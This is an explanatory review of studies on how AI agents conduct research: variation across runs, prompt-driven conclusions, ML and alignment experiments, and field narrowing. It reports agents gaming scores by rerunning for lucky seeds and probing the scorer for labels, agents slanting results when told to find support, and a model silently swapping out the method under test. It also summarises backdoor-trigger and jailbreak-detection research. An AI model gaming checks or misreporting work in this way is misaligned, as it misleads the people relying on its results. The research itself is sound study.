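Gao and Xiao also ran 35 Codex agents, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. A researcher who ran only Codex would have reported that trading volume fell, and might have been very confident in the result because nearly every run agreed. The Claude agents' median estimate was 5.8% growth, because more of them happened to measure volume in dollars.

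### Peer review and copying

After the first round, two AI reviewers criticised each of the 150 reports, and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the spread of estimates changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. Across the six hypotheses, 28% of the revisions moved an estimate towards the median and 36% moved it away.

Good reviews needn't reduce disagreement, though Gao and Xiao treat it as a failure that these reviews didn't. A reviewer can improve a dollar-volume analysis and a share-volume analysis without making their results agree. In Menkveld's finance study, feedback narrowed the spread of human researchers' estimates by 47% over four stages, but the process included more than written reviews, so the comparison isn't direct.

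In the last round, every agent received the five reports the AI reviewers had rated highest. Of the 87 agents that had measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, 62 switched to the variance ratio, which the top reports used. Gao and Xiao report that the spread fell by 80% to 99% within groups of agents that used the same type of measure, but those figures cover only the groups that converged. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), the overall spread for market efficiency increased.

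Gao and Xiao attribute the convergence to imitation. The volume results make it less likely that agents switched to the variance ratio because they had read a better argument for it. After reading the top reports, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If one measure had been more convincing, most of the switches should have gone the same way. Because every agent saw the same five reports, switching in both directions also counts against simple copying, unless the reports disagreed about how to measure volume. Some agents may have changed their measure mainly because the task asked for another revision.

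These results help answer whether papers in a prompt make different users' designs more alike. In the review round, which serves as a rough control, the agents revised their work without seeing the top reports and didn't converge. After they were all given the same five reports, most of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to one measure. Designs could converge in a similar way if researchers all give their agents the best-known papers in a field, although nobody has tested this with researchers working on their own questions.

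### How the prompt changes the conclusion

Agents also respond to what the user seems to want. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran four models about 5,000 times in total on three datasets. They fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, which rules out disagreements like the one over dollars and shares, but the estimates still varied widely. Some runs found that people's policy views match their ideology more closely when they watch more television news, and others found the opposite.

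Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. Some described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and others told the agent to search for supporting results. The strongest version said that the user didn't care how the agent found them. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest version than under the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference.

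An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejected about a third of all the runs as invalid. Excluding these runs reduced the effect of the instructions but didn't remove it. The auditor was also one of the four models tested, and it rejected 18% of its own runs and 48% of Qwen3 Coder's. The difference may reflect the quality of the work, but an auditor from another company would be a useful check.

Alizadeh and colleagues likewise found that a stated belief matters less than an instruction to find support. When the prompt included the belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, the agents' average estimates hardly moved. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20, a change that could be chance.

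By contrast, telling Claude Code to select favourable results raised the number of runs reporting support to 18 of 20. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to missing decision rules, because 12 of the 20 plans did not say what would count as support, compared with 9 under the neutral prompt. That can explain only a small part of the change. Since only 12 runs lacked a rule, at least 6 of the 8 runs with one also reported support, compared with none of the 11 runs with a rule under the neutral prompt.

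### Do many specifications mean many ideas?

Claude Code averaged 52.9 specifications per run, more than three times as many as a human team, but a high count can come from combining a few routine choices rather than from having more ideas. For example, six survey questions, two measures of immigration, two sets of countries and two types of regression give 48 specifications. All 48 are versions of the same survey regression, so they could all share its bias.

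Exact duplicates suggest that much of Claude Code's output is of this kind. The largest group of identical specifications had 18 members for Claude Code, 17 for Codex and 3 for the human teams. The agents' duplicates came mostly from repeated checks of one preferred specification, while the human duplicates came from separate teams that happened to make the same choices.

Long lists of checks also make the similarity scores harder to interpret. Suppose two runs follow the same plan, and each fits four regressions by combining two measures of immigration with two types of model. Comparing every regression in one run with every regression in the other gives 16 pairs. Four pairs are identical and score 1. Eight have one choice in common out of three distinct choices across the pair, and score 0.33. The other four have nothing in common and score 0. The average is 0.42, even though the runs are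 identical. Claude Code's score of about 0.45 could therefore come from varied checks within each run, from different plans across runs, or from both. The human teams' score has the same problem, but their lists were shorter. Comparing only the main specification from each run would give a clearer answer.

Results can differ because of minor coding choices as well as different ideas. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models a simple task using a Canadian province's public appointment records, and made 480 attempts in total. The models had to identify reappointments, calculate a yearly rate for each department and fit a regression. The estimates fell into distinct clusters, apparently because the programs sorted tied records or handled missing names differently. Results varied even at a temperature of zero, which should make them repeatable.

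The extra specifications can still be useful. For example, repeating an analysis while leaving out each country in turn can reveal that the whole result depends on one country. These checks test one design thoroughly, but they can't replace a design that relies on different assumptions. The agents in these studies had little opportunity to propose a different design because they had to work with the data they received.

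### Are repeated runs like independent teams?

James O'Donovan (2026), who discussed *AI "Errors"* at a finance conference, objects that the 158 runs and the 164 teams are not equivalent, because the teams are different researchers while the runs come from a single agent. A closer human equivalent to the runs would be one judge deciding the same case on different days. We would expect one judge to vary less than a panel of judges, so part of the runs' narrower range may not be specific to AI.

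The objection also applies to Alizadeh and colleagues' comparison. Codex's similarity of 0.70 measures how consistent one agent is with itself, while the human figure of 0.45 measures similarity between different teams. Finding out whether Codex is unusually consistent would require asking the same people to analyse the data again after they had forgotten their first attempt.

For homogenisation, though, the comparison that O'Donovan criticises is often the relevant one. If 20 teams that would have analysed the data themselves all give the task to Codex, 20 runs of one agent replace 20 human analyses. It would be a mistake to treat agreement between those runs as independent confirmation, because shared errors don't average out.

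Using several models adds variety to some choices. Sonnet and Opus preferred different measures of market efficiency, and Codex favoured share volume much more than the Claude agents did. But on the immigration question, the median similarity between Claude Code and Codex specifications was 0.55, compared with 0.45 between human specifications. In the finance studies, GPT-5.2 and both Claude models always fitted a line, so combining them would not have produced any analyses of the type most human teams chose.

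A second model can also miss a decisive adjustment. Gao and Xiao had Claude agents list and test reasonable alternative analyses for ten published papers, then repeated the process with GPT-5.6 Sol. The two assessments reached the same overall verdict on six papers. On one of the other four, GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed adjusting for a trend that had begun before the event under study. The published result held in 46% of its alternatives, compared with 10% in the Claude assessment, which always made that adjustment.

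Human teams aren't fully independent either. They learn from the same textbooks, and most of the finance teams chose the same method, which can badly distort daily data. Repeated runs with one fixed prompt may also understate the variety in ordinary use, because researchers word their requests differently, inspect the output and ask for changes. O'Donovan doubts that anyone uses AI the way these experiments do, and suggests comparing guided agents, unguided agents, people working alone and people working with AI. None of these studies includes people working with AI, so they don't show how much a researcher's supervision changes an agent's default choices.

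## How agents design machine-learning and AI safety experiments

Agents that analyse a fixed dataset can vary only the analysis. In machine learning, an agent can also invent a method, choose the training data, decide what to compare the method with and run the whole experiment on a rented computer. These extra choices give it more chances to fall back on a default, but it also gets results that can show the default doesn't work.

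### Defaults that survive instructions

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have language models produce a machine-learning paper with little human help. Agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro combined pairs of published papers into new ideas and planned the experiments, and Claude Code wrote and ran the code. Three attempts failed, and the fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required first authors to be AI systems and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

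Trehan and Chopra call one recurring failure "bias toward training data defaults". The models kept returning to popular tools even when their instructions named something else. In a project on the card game Hanabi, the model installed a well-known but unmaintained software library. When told to use an alternative, it later blamed unrelated errors on the replacement and switched back. In another project, the model ignored a separate context field in a set of harmful test prompts because it assumed the data had the usual format.

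A third project needed a working copy of Dreamer, a method in which an AI learns a simulation of its environment and practises inside it. The prompt mentioned modern practices, so the model rewrote all of the original TensorFlow code in PyTorch, a more popular framework. That was a defensible reading of the prompt, but the rewrite introduced errors. One replaced the real rewards with zeros, so part of the system had nothing to learn from. The copy was meant to be the baseline, but it scored 95% below published results, which made any comparison with it meaningless.

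A default library does little harm if it works, but in the remaining project a default method replaced the idea being tested. The project was meant to train a model of an unpredictable environment together with a planner that searches through a tree of possible futures. Training was so slow that it completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour. Claude Code then replaced the tree search with an actor-critic method, a standard technique in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. The tree search was central to the new idea, so the experiment no longer tested that idea. A separate agent that checked the output noticed the substitution.

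Gaps in the published record can mislead agents too. For the Dreamer project, an agent proposed training the simulation to match a vision-language model's representation of a scene instead of the scene's pixels. An author of one of the source papers replied that this was one of the first things they had tried, and that such methods can lose fine detail needed for control. Researchers seldom publish attempts like this, which is probably also why models propose so few null hypotheses.

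The successful project did move away from its first design. It began with the hypothesis that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) makes the model's answers inconsistent, so inconsistency could serve as a warning. A detector based on this idea missed 85% to 98% of the prompts it should have flagged. An agent responsible for revisions then turned the project into a study of that failure. Well-trained models often refuse in nearly identical words, and the detector had treated that consistency as a sign of safety.

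Four ideas, with one or two runs each, are too few to show how common any of these failures are. The models are from 2025, and people ended most of the failed experiments instead of letting the agents try to recover.

### Six days on an unpublished question

By mid-2026, engineering was no longer the main obstacle. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, then asked that paper's authors to review the result as if for a conference. The agents couldn't look up the findings, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same question.

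The research questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for tabular data, such as hospital records, has become less accurate on new cases whose correct answers nobody knows yet. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and web access.

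The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personality paper | Tabular paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Originality was not the weakest point of either paper. Both specialist reviewers said that the agents' initial hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. The agents went wrong later, when those hypotheses ran into problems.

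The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration covering three methods. After five hours it had some positive results from one method and ignored the other two. The tabular agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It then stopped looking for an alarm that used the model's inner workings and wrote a paper arguing that using them offered no advantage. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, said the agent committed a "proof by example" fallacy when it concluded from a few failed signals that no signal could work.

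Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, so weak tests put that idea at the greatest risk of being wrongly dropped. Suppose three ideas would all work, but a quick experiment detects a working idea only 40% of the time. An agent that drops an idea after one failed experiment would lose the most ambitious one 60% of the time, and both of the two most ambitious 36% of the time. An experiment that detected working ideas 80% of the time would cut those figures to 20% and 4%. The agents could have afforded larger experiments, since both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

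Other design choices were arbitrary. The personality agent had no principled reason for picking the five traits it studied (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical). It measured them mainly by counting words typical of each trait. Since it had trained the models on text typical of those traits, a model could score well just by changing its vocabulary. David Africa, who reviewed that paper, suggested starting from an established set of personality traits.

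A separate AI reviewer read the agents' drafts over as many as fifteen rounds, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the faults that human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they didn't redesign their studies. It is unclear whether the AI reviewer can recognise good research, because it had only bad papers to judge.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular task with Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the software around the model had caused the earlier agent's poor result. The new agent managed its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses, which left little for a larger test of the best one. It did find a real dataset in which conditions had changed, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. But it also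 ended with a negative finding and no new contribution.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own solutions in mind. Africa remarked that the agent's paper missed the point of the original, but that complaint is fair only if the agent's question made the point clear. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS ran its process twice, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time. That inconsistency matters most for borderline papers, though, and these two were not borderline.

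The set-up may have encouraged the negative papers, because the agents had to submit something and couldn't report that they had failed. Nobody gave other researchers the same question and six days to work on it, so the study doesn't show that people would have done better. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. They disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on an early conclusion.

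### Predicting a paper's missing experiments

Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth doing. A test from August 2026 looked at one part of it, which is knowing what further experiments a surprising result needs. The procedure was as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.8 split an AI safety paper into separate claims and marked one as the main finding.
2. It removed the other claims from the text, including any mention of them in the abstract and introduction.
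3. Seven models read what was left and proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments, stating for each what to change, what to measure and what a result would establish.
4. Opus 4.8 compared the proposals with the hidden claims. A match required the same manipulation and a comparable measurement, but the proposal didn't have to predict the right result.

Each model made four attempts at each paper. The table shows how many hidden claims the models found between them at 64 proposals, and the average for the best single model.

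| Subject of the paper | Hidden claims | Found by any model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a written specification of values | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Whether models notice text inserted into their own answers | 12 | 10 | 8.8 |
| How pretraining data affects alignment | 9 | 7 | 5.2 |
| Misbehaviour that appears only after a trigger | 7 | 2 | 2.0 |

The pooled figures favor the models because they draw on up to 1,792 proposals for one paper (seven models, four attempts each, 64 proposals per attempt). Finding all eight hidden claims among those proposals shows that the models can propose the experiments, but not that they would choose them. A researcher without the original paper would have to pick out the useful proposals.

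The low score comes from a paper about a model fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary recipes and poisonous fish recipes. The model passed the usual safety test but gave harmful answers when the prompt mentioned fish or the sea. The models being tested found two natural follow-ups: varying the proportion of poisonous recipes, and checking whether further safety training removes the trigger.

The other five hidden claims all concerned inoculation prompting. In this technique, the training examples include an instruction to behave badly, such as a statement that the model is an evil assistant. The aim is for the model to associate the bad behaviour with that instruction instead of learning to behave badly in general. The paper found that this works on the standard test but fails once a trigger appears. No model proposed studying inoculation prompting. Even after reading one of the five claims,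 three of the strongest models found the most closely related claim in only about a quarter of 35 attempts. They never found two of the others.

The score of 2 out of 7 understates the models' performance because it counts one missed connection five times. If inoculation prompting counts as a single idea, the models found two ideas out of three. The miss is still informative, because inoculation prompting links the result to a separate line of research, while the two ideas they found are variations on the existing experiment.

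Some of the proposals that didn't match were good experiments. One would test prompts at increasing distances in meaning from fish, to see whether the trigger's effect stops abruptly or fades gradually. Another would poison every recipe except the fish ones. A third would ask a tester who hadn't seen the training data to find the trigger. These counted as misses because the test measures how well a model predicts what particular authors did. A high score can therefore mean that the model and the authors both thought in typical ways. The test also didn't include a human comparison, and another safety researcher given the same shortened paper might have missed inoculation prompting too.

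The sample is too small to rank the models. For example, GPT-5.5's average of 8.8 on one paper has a margin of error of plus or minus 2.0. Opus 4.8 was one of the seven models tested, but it also split the papers into claims and judged the matches. GPT-5.5 found 1.2 to 1.5 times as many claims when it split the same papers, so the number of hidden claims depends on which model splits them.

The test's author first reported that Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 had memorised the paper on pretraining data, and left both out of that paper's pooled score. The author corrected this after a reader pointed out that Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, two months before the paper. The two models had probably claimed to recognise something they had never seen. In a new check, none of the seven models could name any of the paper's authors from its title. Leaving the two models out can only have lowered the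 pooled score of 7 out of 9, since adding them can't reduce the number of claims found.

### Automated alignment researchers

Agents have done much better when an experiment returns a score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a problem from AI alignment: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. The score, called performance gap recovered, is

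$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

where *a* is accuracy and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the new method reaches 75%, the score is 0.75.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they could invent new methods, worked a combined 800 hours, and could submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked. Some retrained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result, and some worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. None of the authors had predicted these tricks.

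In the follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner covered more problems and used stricter safeguards. They asked agents to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, wrote up a training method before testing it, trained the model for about half an hour and posted the outcome for the others.

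Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the starting model's result and a perfect one. Its total score was the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore get a total of zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%. This prevented an agent from succeeding by exploiting one easy benchmark.

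For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety wrote 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck.

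The agents mostly proposed the same method for a given fault. For sycophancy, 98% of proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a well-known 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The dominant method differed between faults, and for two faults the agents switched methods halfway through when another scored better.

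People drew on the same literature as the agents and sometimes came up with similar ideas. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method share a core mechanism, which is training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure.

### Whether uniform methods cost anything

To test whether less typical methods would do better, Chen and colleagues reran two searches with a filter that let agents train only methods an LLM judge rated as surprising enough. The winning method's novelty rating, on a scale of 1 to 100, rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The filtered searches scored at least as well as the unfiltered ones. But in a separate audit, where another model invented new situations to provoke sycophancy or power seeking, the more novel method was much safer on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. LLM judges are unreliable on novelty,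 so these ratings are only a rough guide, and opposite results on two faults are too little evidence to show whether more novel methods work better.

Restricting the type of method had a much larger effect. When agents working on sycophancy could use only supervised fine-tuning on example answers, their best method closed 4.5% of the distance, or 6.0% with only public data. Without the restriction, their best method closed 26.4%. The run that reached 4.5% tried more methods than any other, so more searching didn't help. Each restriction had only one run, but the gap is large. Apparently, an agent that defaults to the wrong type of method could search for a long time without making up for it.

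### Different starting directions

People can try to widen a search by giving each agent a different starting point. In the April study, Wen and colleagues compared nine agents assigned different directions with nine that chose their own. The directed group improved faster and finished higher. The undirected agents quickly concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels.

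They measured this concentration with Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p* is the share of agents using approach *i*. Nine agents on nine approaches have an entropy of 3.17 bits. If six use self-training and the other three each use something different, it falls to 1.45, and if all nine use the same approach, it is zero.

The directions worked best when they were vague. In smaller development runs, Claude wrote many specific ideas in advance, and agents that worked from them did much worse. Many of these ideas again clustered around self-training, and others sounded sensible but failed in practice.

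In the April study, people chose the problem, built the datasets, defined the score and proposed directions for the agents. The newsletter Import AI (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, understates their role by describing the proposed directions as their only meaningful contribution. The August study tested whether agents need human directions. Thirty runs that each started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 runs without one.

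Giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't help either when Chen and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks, with seven teams in each condition. Teams with different ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams whose members shared one idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run every kind of team was near 0.4 bits. The teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

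The August result is better supported, because the April comparison had only one team in each condition. The experiments also differed in ways that could explain the disagreement. The August agents ran on a newer model, shared a survey of the literature and were allowed to abandon the human idea after a fair try. Many of the ten faults in the August study had well-known remedies, whereas the standard methods for weak-to-strong training scored poorly. Directions may help more when the literature doesn't contain a method that works, but nobody has tested that.

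### How far the methods transferred

A method that raises one score may exploit something peculiar to that test. Wen and colleagues took two methods that agents had discovered on chat data and tried them on mathematics and coding. The best one worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse there. They also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by half a point, which is within the noise. They tried only one way of extracting the model's own judgments, and suspect it wasn't the right one.

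The August methods transferred more reliably. For each fault, the top method beat the starting model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the fault in most of the automated audits.

Much of this depended on which benchmarks people had chosen. When agents tried to improve results on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the data a model reads), their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse.

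As a side effect, the methods also reduced the ability to follow detailed instructions for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The study's check on general ability did not flag these drops, as it could detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The 65% is not an independent test result, because the agent had used the same audit to choose its training data. Anthropic's summary of the study, *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, adds that nobody checked whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

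### Trying ideas that people neglected

An agent can also broaden research by testing old ideas. In one case reported on an online forum, Claude improved sparse autoencoders by trying published ideas that others had neglected. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The ideas weren't new, so the agent would score low on novelty. But researchers can't test every published idea, and an agent that is cheap to run can test some of those they passed over.

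The April study supports this to some extent, because agents succeeded in several directions that its authors had expected to fail and might never have chosen to test. Neither example shows how many neglected ideas are worth testing, since a report of what worked leaves out how often such attempts fail.

### Tasks with a score and questions without one

The August agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also wrote the two rejected papers, so the model can't explain why one project succeeded and the other failed. The most obvious difference between the projects is that the August agents had a score.

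An agent that can score its methods can make up for poor judgment with repeated attempts, because it doesn't have to know in advance which method is good. Suppose each method it tries has a 2% chance of being good, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one good method is 11% in six attempts and 95% in 150 (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). The chance is lower when the attempts resemble each other, as the agents' methods did.

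The agents with open questions had to decide what would count as a good result. Their AI reviewers pointed out problems, but a list of criticisms doesn't rank the alternatives as a benchmark does. The reviewers also mixed serious problems with many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, whereas the April agents repeatedly exploited their scoring system. In the August study, monitors caught agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier result.

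This contrast doesn't come from a controlled experiment. The August study used teams of agents and small models that train quickly, and success meant improving on a starting point, whereas the papers had to meet the standard of a top conference. A cleaner test would be to take one of the ten faults, withhold the benchmarks from the agents and check whether they still find methods that work.

Questions that agents choose themselves are harder still to evaluate. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents picked their own questions and wrote five papers. Two AI reviewers read each paper twice, without seeing the code or data. The paper calls these assessments uncalibrated because nobody has compared them with human decisions. The 20 reviews also cover only five papers, so they are weak evidence of how well agents choose questions in general.

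Wen and colleagues suggest that if taste means choosing directions that turn out well, researchers may not need it, because trying a diverse set of directions could achieve the same result. This strategy is plausible when each attempt takes few resources and success is easy to recognise. It doesn't help with faults that have no benchmark, and Chen and colleagues note that some faults have none because they are new or were too minor in weaker models.

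Other faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days. A search of 150 half-hour attempts takes about three days on one processor. If each attempt took three days, the search would take 450 days, and choosing the right experiments in advance would matter much more.

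## Whether AI use narrows whole fields of research

Even if AI tools give everyone similar advice, a field won't necessarily narrow, because researchers can ignore the advice or use the time they save to try something unusual. Testing for narrowing requires looking at what whole fields publish. The largest studies do report it, but they define AI use very differently, and some of the narrowing began before chatbots existed.

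### Forty-one million papers in the natural sciences

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where many researchers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

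"AI" here means any machine-learning method that appears in a paper's title or abstract. The most common include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which are decades older than chatbots. Language models qualify too, but a biologist who asked ChatGPT for an experimental design and didn't mention it in the title or abstract would count as a non-user. The results therefore mainly concern machine learning as a research tool, and they provide little evidence about the effect of asking a chatbot what to study.

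To find the AI papers, Hao and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on papers from AI journals and conferences. They used one copy for titles and another for abstracts, and averaged the two outputs to classify each paper. They flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. On 1,320 papers labelled by experts, the classifier had an F1-score of 0.875. A perfect score is 1, and both missed papers and false alarms lower it.

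That score may overstate the classifier's accuracy. A random sample of 1,320 papers would contain only about ten that used AI, so the test sample presumably included extra ones. When AI papers are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the papers flagged. Wrongly flagging 0.3% of ordinary papers would add about 123,000 papers, or 40% of everything flagged. But mixing ordinary papers into the AI group would probably hide differences between the groups rather than create them.

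Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. The expected time before junior researchers led their first project was 7.33 years for those who used AI and 8.70 years for those who didn't.

AI probably didn't cause all of this. The career analysis classified researchers as AI users if they had written at least one AI paper. If 0.75% of papers used AI at random, a researcher with 50 papers would have a 31% chance of being classified as an AI user, and a researcher with five papers would have a 4% chance. AI users would therefore look more productive even if AI had no effect. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which removes some of this bias, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation.

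### The 4.63% smaller range of topics

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with embeddings of each paper's title and abstract. In each field they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random. For each sample they found the average position *c* of the embeddings *p*, then took the distance from *c* to the farthest paper:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KE} = \max_{i}\,\lVert p_i - c\rVert$$

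They call this distance "knowledge extent". They repeated the draw 1,000 times and compared the medians. The AI papers' median extent was 4.63% smaller. It was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

A single outlying paper determines each score. Five papers at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a line have an extent of 2, and so do five papers at −2, 0, 0, 0 and 2, although three of those are at the same point. Hao and colleagues therefore also calculated the entropy of each group's distribution. Entropy was lower for AI papers, which suggests that they cluster more as well as having a smaller extent.

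The paper describes AI adoption as shrinking the range of topics scientists study, but it compares papers that use AI with other papers, rather than comparing the same field before and after AI. Adding AI papers to a field doesn't remove the others, so the field narrows only if the scientists who wrote the AI papers would otherwise have worked on more varied topics. AI papers make up 0.75% of the literature, so a random sample of 1,000 papers contains seven or eight of them, and leaving them out would hardly change the sample's range.

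Papers that share any method, not only AI, may resemble each other more than papers that don't. Comparing papers that use AI with papers that use, say, electron microscopy would show whether AI is unusual in this respect.

### The 22% lower engagement

The other main result is that papers citing the same earlier work cited each other less often when that work used AI. Engagement, the share of pairs of these papers in which one cites the other, was 22% lower. For example, ten papers form 45 pairs, so nine citations among them give an engagement of 20%, and a 22% reduction would lower it to 15.6%.

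Hao and colleagues interpret this as "lonely crowds" of researchers who gather around popular topics without building on each other's work. But they also found that an AI paper and the papers citing it cover a 3.46% wider range of topics than a non-AI paper and the papers citing it. A cardiologist and a geologist who use the same image classifier will both cite the paper that introduced it, but they have little reason to cite each other. Some of the lower engagement may therefore come from methods spreading to distant topics.

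*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI adoption to papers that are more novel and more often cited. Novelty is high where researchers adapt AI to their own field instead of using it as a ready-made tool. Papers can become more novel even as the range of topics they cover narrows.

### Computer science after each breakthrough

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied computer science, which Hao and colleagues had left out. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract of 7.2 million papers published since 1990. For each year, they computed the keywords' Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. It stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind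 today's language models. By 2025 it had risen to 0.33.

AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to over 55% in the same period, partly because people changed fields. Lu and colleagues counted 918,862 changes in researchers' main area between AI, systems and theory, and 53.81% of these were moves into AI. At most, the remaining 46.19% were moves out of AI, so AI's net gain was at least 7.6% of all moves, or about 70,000.

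They also tracked ideas, treating each noun in a title or abstract as one. A noun enters the count when at least ten papers use it in one year and at least ten in the next, and it dies after three years below that standard. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that started the deep-learning boom, and again after the Transformer, then declined each time. The number of active nouns followed an S-shaped curve in each period:

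$$L(t) = n_0 + \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

Here *n*₀ is the starting level, *K* the room for growth, *r* the growth rate and *t*₀ the year of fastest growth. Towards the end of each period, the count fell below the curve, modestly after AlexNet and steeply after the Transformer. Lu and colleagues conclude from this that the ideas from bigger breakthroughs run out faster.

The evidence for this conclusion is much weaker than the evidence for concentration. The full model adds a date and a rate of decline, which brings it to six adjustable numbers. The years from 2012 to 2017 supply at most six annual counts, so the model could fit almost any path. The dip after 2022 is even less certain, as Lu and colleagues accept. A noun from 2024 counts only if enough papers from 2025 also use it, and the data come from December 2025, when the database may still have been missing many of that year's papers.

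### Researchers who adopt language models

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, searched 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 for signs of language-model use. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, identified the words it used more often, and dated each researcher's adoption from the first abstract that showed the same pattern. They excluded the core AI subfields from the analysis of output because the rapid growth of AI research could have distorted the results.

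After researchers adopted AI, their output rose relative to similar non-adopters by 36.2% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (mainly social science). Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, up to 89.3%, which suggests much of the benefit came from help with written English. The method has a weakness similar to that of the career comparison. Someone in a productive spell posts more abstracts, so is more likely to be detected as an AI user, which can make the spell look like a result of adoption.

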